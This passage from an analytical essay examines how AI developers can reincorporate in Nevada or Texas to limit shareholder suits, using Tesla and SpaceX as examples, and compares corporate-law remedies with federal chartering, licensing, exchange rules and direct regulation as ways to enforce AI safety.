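### What Nevada and Texas offer

| | Delaware | Nevada | Texas, for listed companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What directors must have done to owe damages | Acted disloyally or in bad faith, if the charter has an exculpation clause | Committed a breach involving intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law | Much the same as Nevada, or exceeded the company's legal powers |
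| Stake needed for an ordinary derivative suit | Any | Any | Whatever the company sets, up to 3% |
| Deals with a controlling shareholder | Protected after approval by disinterested directors or shareholders | Presumed fair after approval by disinterested directors | A court can confirm in advance that the approving directors are independent |

Public.Law's *NRS 78.138* gives Nevada's test for directors' liability. A board that knowingly breaks an AI safety statute risks liability in Delaware, Nevada and Texas. The three states probably differ most in how they treat a board that never set up a way to receive safety reports. Delaware courts can infer bad faith from that failure. A shareholder in Nevada or Texas would have to persuade a judge that it was intentional misconduct, which is possible but harder.

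The Texas threshold comes from SB 29 (*Relating to the formation, governance, and internal management of domestic entities*), a 2025 act that lets a listed company require shareholders to hold a minimum stake before bringing a derivative suit, as long as the minimum "does not exceed three percent of the outstanding shares". Some unlisted companies with at least 500 shareholders can opt in. A company can choose a lower figure or none, but its board can write the maximum into the bylaws without asking shareholders.

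At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% threshold is $30 billion of stock. Shareholders may pool their holdings, so small investors could reach it together. *Delaware and Texas Are Moving Toward India on Shareholder Rights* (Sautter and Baheti, 2026) reports that one in five American families owns stock directly, with a median holding of about $15,000. To reach the threshold, two million families with that holding would each have to put their entire portfolio into the developer.

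Small investors trying to assemble a 3% stake would also have to find one another. Brokers hold most of their shares in the brokers' own names, so these investors can get a list of fellow shareholders only through the company. Texas lets a listed company refuse a shareholder access to its records if it reasonably expects that shareholder to sue. Large index funds sometimes own 3% of a company, but they seldom bring derivative suits.

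The threshold survived its first challenge. A shareholder of Southwest Airlines complained to the board in April 2025 about the end of free checked bags. SB 29 took effect on May 14, and The Texas Lawbook reports that Southwest adopted a bylaw setting the threshold at 3% two days later. The shareholder sued in July, and a federal court in Texas dismissed the case in March 2026 because he owned too little stock, according to Sidley. He was not a sympathetic plaintiff, since he held only one or two hundred shares and regularly sued companies. But an AI developer could respond to a serious safety complaint in the same way, by raising the threshold before the shareholder sues.

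### Elon Musk's companies

Before Tesla's shareholders voted in 2024 to reincorporate in Texas, the board assured them that their rights in Delaware and Texas were "substantially equivalent", according to PRI's *Amend the Bylaws To Repeal 3% Derivative Suit Ownership Threshold*, a shareholder proposal. That may well have been a fair description at the time, but Texas changed its law a year later. Tesla adopted a 3% ownership threshold for derivative suits the next day, May 15, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Moves to Stymie Shareholder Lawsuits After Musk Pay Saga* (2025). By October 2026, a 3% stake was worth about $42 billion. A proposal to repeal the threshold failed at the 2025 annual meeting, as Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws* reports.

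SpaceX matters more here because it owns xAI. It moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, according to Fortune (2026), and sold shares to the public in June 2026. Under the terms in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a draft of its prospectus, shareholders need a 3% stake to bring a derivative suit or put most proposals to a shareholder vote. The terms also send disputes to a Texas business court, with arbitration as a fallback, and bar class actions. Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* values a 3% stake at roughly $53 billion at the offering price. Deminor has an interest in the matter because it helps investors sue companies, but the arithmetic is right.

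Suppose xAI's engineers warned SpaceX's directors that a model was dangerous and that releasing it would break a safety statute, and the directors released it anyway. If SpaceX were incorporated in Delaware, a pension fund with a few thousand dollars of its stock could sue the directors over that decision, but as things stand even a fund with $10 billion of stock could not. That fund could still sue over false statements to investors, because federal securities law applies whichever state a company incorporates in.

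The defence of such terms is that investors knew about them and bought the shares anyway. Chatman (2026), in *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance*, describes Delaware as letting companies write many of their own rules but keeping "a judge nearby", whereas Texas generally enforces whatever the statute permits and the company has disclosed. She takes seriously the pension funds' reply that index funds may have to buy the stock even if they dislike the terms. A further problem for AI safety is that the people a model might harm never accepted the terms, even if investors did. Those people could not have sued the directors in Delaware either, though they might have benefited from a shareholder who could.

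### How many companies leave

Most companies do not change where they are incorporated. About 67% of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, and Anderson found that lawyers agreed there was no mass exodus. Nevada and Texas had attracted 29 announced moves in 2026 by the middle of the year, compared with 36 in all of 2025. The shift is larger among companies going public. *DExit* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, puts Delaware's share of these companies at just under 62% in 2025, down from over 80% in the previous three years.

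The overall numbers may be a poor guide to what AI developers will do, though. According to the law firm Foley, most public companies that proposed changing where they were incorporated between January 2024 and March 2026 were technology companies led or controlled by their founders. Several of the leading AI developers fit that description fairly well.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 as a Delaware corporation, five months after SpaceX had shown that investors would buy shares in a Texas one. This is evidence that developers do not always choose the most lenient state, although Anthropic had less to gain from incorporating in Texas because its founders already had so many votes.

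### Applying one state's rules to another state's companies

Since the 1970s, California has tried to stop companies from avoiding its company law by incorporating elsewhere. Section 2115 of its Corporations Code applies many of the state's company rules, including the standard of care for directors, to a company incorporated in another state if it meets two tests. Holders with California addresses must own more than half of its voting shares, and the average of the percentages of its property, payroll and sales in California must exceed 50%.

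VantagePoint, a venture capital firm, tried to use the section to block a merger involving Examen, a Delaware company. It owned 83% of Examen's preferred stock. California law would have given the preferred stock a separate vote, which VantagePoint could have used to stop the deal, but under Delaware law all the shares voted together. Examen sued in Delaware five days before VantagePoint sued in California. The California court paused its case, and the Delaware Supreme Court applied Delaware law.

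A California court might decide differently, and H2O's legal casebook *VantagePoint v. Examen Inc* still calls the section "a live issue" there. Even then, the section would not cover most AI developers. A hypothetical company with 80% of its payroll, 30% of its property and 15% of its sales in California would average about 42% and fail the test. The section also exempts companies listed on several named exchanges, according to FindLaw. The list appears to omit Nasdaq's top tier, according to the National Law Review, but that omission would be a weak basis for governing AI.

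California could write a new section with wider tests for AI developers. Its own courts, and eventually probably the US Supreme Court, would then have to accept an exception that Delaware's courts say the Constitution forbids. A safer approach is to regulate developers' conduct and leave their shareholders' rights alone. SB 53 already requires large developers to pass employees' warnings to their directors every quarter, wherever they are incorporated. The more such a rule resembles a duty to shareholders, the more open it is to challenge under the internal affairs doctrine.

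### What federal law, exchanges and contracts could do

Congress faces much smaller legal obstacles, though it would have to pass a bill and the president would have to sign it. It can charter companies itself, as it does with national banks, and its power to regulate interstate commerce would very probably let it require a federal charter for any company that trains or sells advanced models in the United States. A valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, and California's section 2115 already exempts companies with a federal charter, according to California Corporate & Securities Law's *Exceptions To Section 2115*. The requirement would have to depend on doing business in the United States, because if it depended on having a state charter, a developer could avoid it by incorporating abroad.

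A licence could achieve much the same result without a new kind of company. A statute could require a licence for training above some level and limit licences to developers with, for example, an independent safety committee. A state could impose this requirement on activity within its borders, but a developer might then train its models in another state.

Stock exchanges already require listed companies to follow governance rules, such as having an independent audit committee, regardless of where they are incorporated. But the rules have large exemptions for founder-controlled companies, which SpaceX says in its draft prospectus that it will use, and they don't cover private companies such as OpenAI. Exchanges, now including new ones in Texas, also compete for listings, so none is likely to adopt safety rules alone. The Securities and Exchange Commission could not simply order them to do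 so. In 1990 a federal appeals court struck down the commission's rule on shareholder voting rights because Congress had not given it the power to make such a rule. Safety rules would probably need a statute too.

Government contracts need the least new law, because the government, as the buyer, can largely choose its terms. The president can set many of them by executive order, within limits set by Congress. But the contracts bind only companies that want the business, and a government can use them to discourage caution as easily as to require it. Anthropic lost federal work in 2026 for refusing to loosen its limits on military use.

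### Promises not to move

A state with something to offer can also bargain for a promise from a company, as California did when OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters there. But a company can be incorporated in a different state from its headquarters, so OpenAI could in principle convert from a Delaware to a Nevada corporation without moving anyone out of San Francisco. It would have to notify California if the conversion materially reduced the Foundation's special rights.

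A promise meant to stop forum shopping should therefore name the state of incorporation, specify who can enforce the promise in court, and bind any successor company. Tesla's case suggests that the company should also promise not to use later changes in its home state's law to reduce shareholders' rights, since the threshold came after Tesla's move.

Developers can bind themselves without a state requiring it. A charter can require a larger majority for a conversion, or the consent of a trust or foundation. These requirements work only as long as whoever holds the veto is willing to use it, but they are very easy to add.

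### American parents and Chinese developers

British and European company law has even less power over an American parent. The Companies Act imposes duties on Google DeepMind's directors but not on Alphabet's. It extends some duties to a "shadow director", someone whose instructions a board habitually follows. But a parent company does not become one, for the purposes of directors' general duties, merely because its subsidiary's board follows its instructions. If Parliament removed that exception, Alphabet would owe duties to DeepMind, though a British court would struggle to supervise decisions made in California, and Alphabet could move the work out of Britain.

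Company law in the EU is mostly national, and companies there can also choose where to incorporate. In *Centros* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of an English company, even though its Danish owners had formed it to avoid Danish capital rules. The EU can impose rules on an American parent company that sells there, as it does through the AI Act, but those rules are direct regulation rather than company law.

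Western company law cannot determine whose interests the directors of a company in Hangzhou must serve. China's company law, whose current version took effect in July 2024, requires companies to consider employees, consumers and the public interest, but only Chinese institutions can enforce it. A Chinese developer that sold shares in New York would have to make honest disclosures to investors there, but it could avoid that duty by not selling shares there. If a Chinese company publishes a model for anyone to download, even a ban on selling it in the West would have limited effect.

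### Direct regulation can lose developers too

Supporters of company law can fairly point out that regulators also face competition from other jurisdictions. A developer could train its models in a country without strict rules, use them there for its own research, and not sell them in countries with strict ones. A rule that slowed every American developer would still leave Chinese developers free to continue.

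A developer can leave a jurisdiction's company law more easily than it can escape rules on where it trains or sells its models. Changing its legal home takes a vote and some paperwork, whereas moving the training of advanced models takes data centres, electricity and staff willing to relocate. Leaving a market means giving up its customers. To use invented figures, a developer that earned $4 billion a year in profit from Europe would comply with European rules that cost it $1 billion. Governments have less leverage over training and internal use, which need no customers. Export controls on chips can make those activities harder to move, and governments can negotiate with one another about testing and training, but they are unlikely to agree on whom each other's company directors should serve.

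### Rulings and moves that would answer the question

A court ruling would help show how easily AI developers can escape a state's company law by incorporating elsewhere. A shareholder might challenge a developer that left Delaware while a safety complaint was pending, which would test the exception in the TripAdvisor case. Or a state might apply an AI-specific governance rule to a company incorporated elsewhere, and the US Supreme Court might decide whether the state can do so.

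It is also unclear how developers would respond if the law became stricter. So far they have had little reason to leave Delaware, because no court there has held an AI developer's directors liable over safety. If one did, researchers could track which developers proposed to leave over the next two years and compare them with founder-controlled technology companies that the ruling didn't affect. They should also include developers that considered moving but stayed, and find out who stopped them. If a trust or foundation blocked a founder who wanted to leave, that would be especially good evidence that a developer can bind itself to stay.
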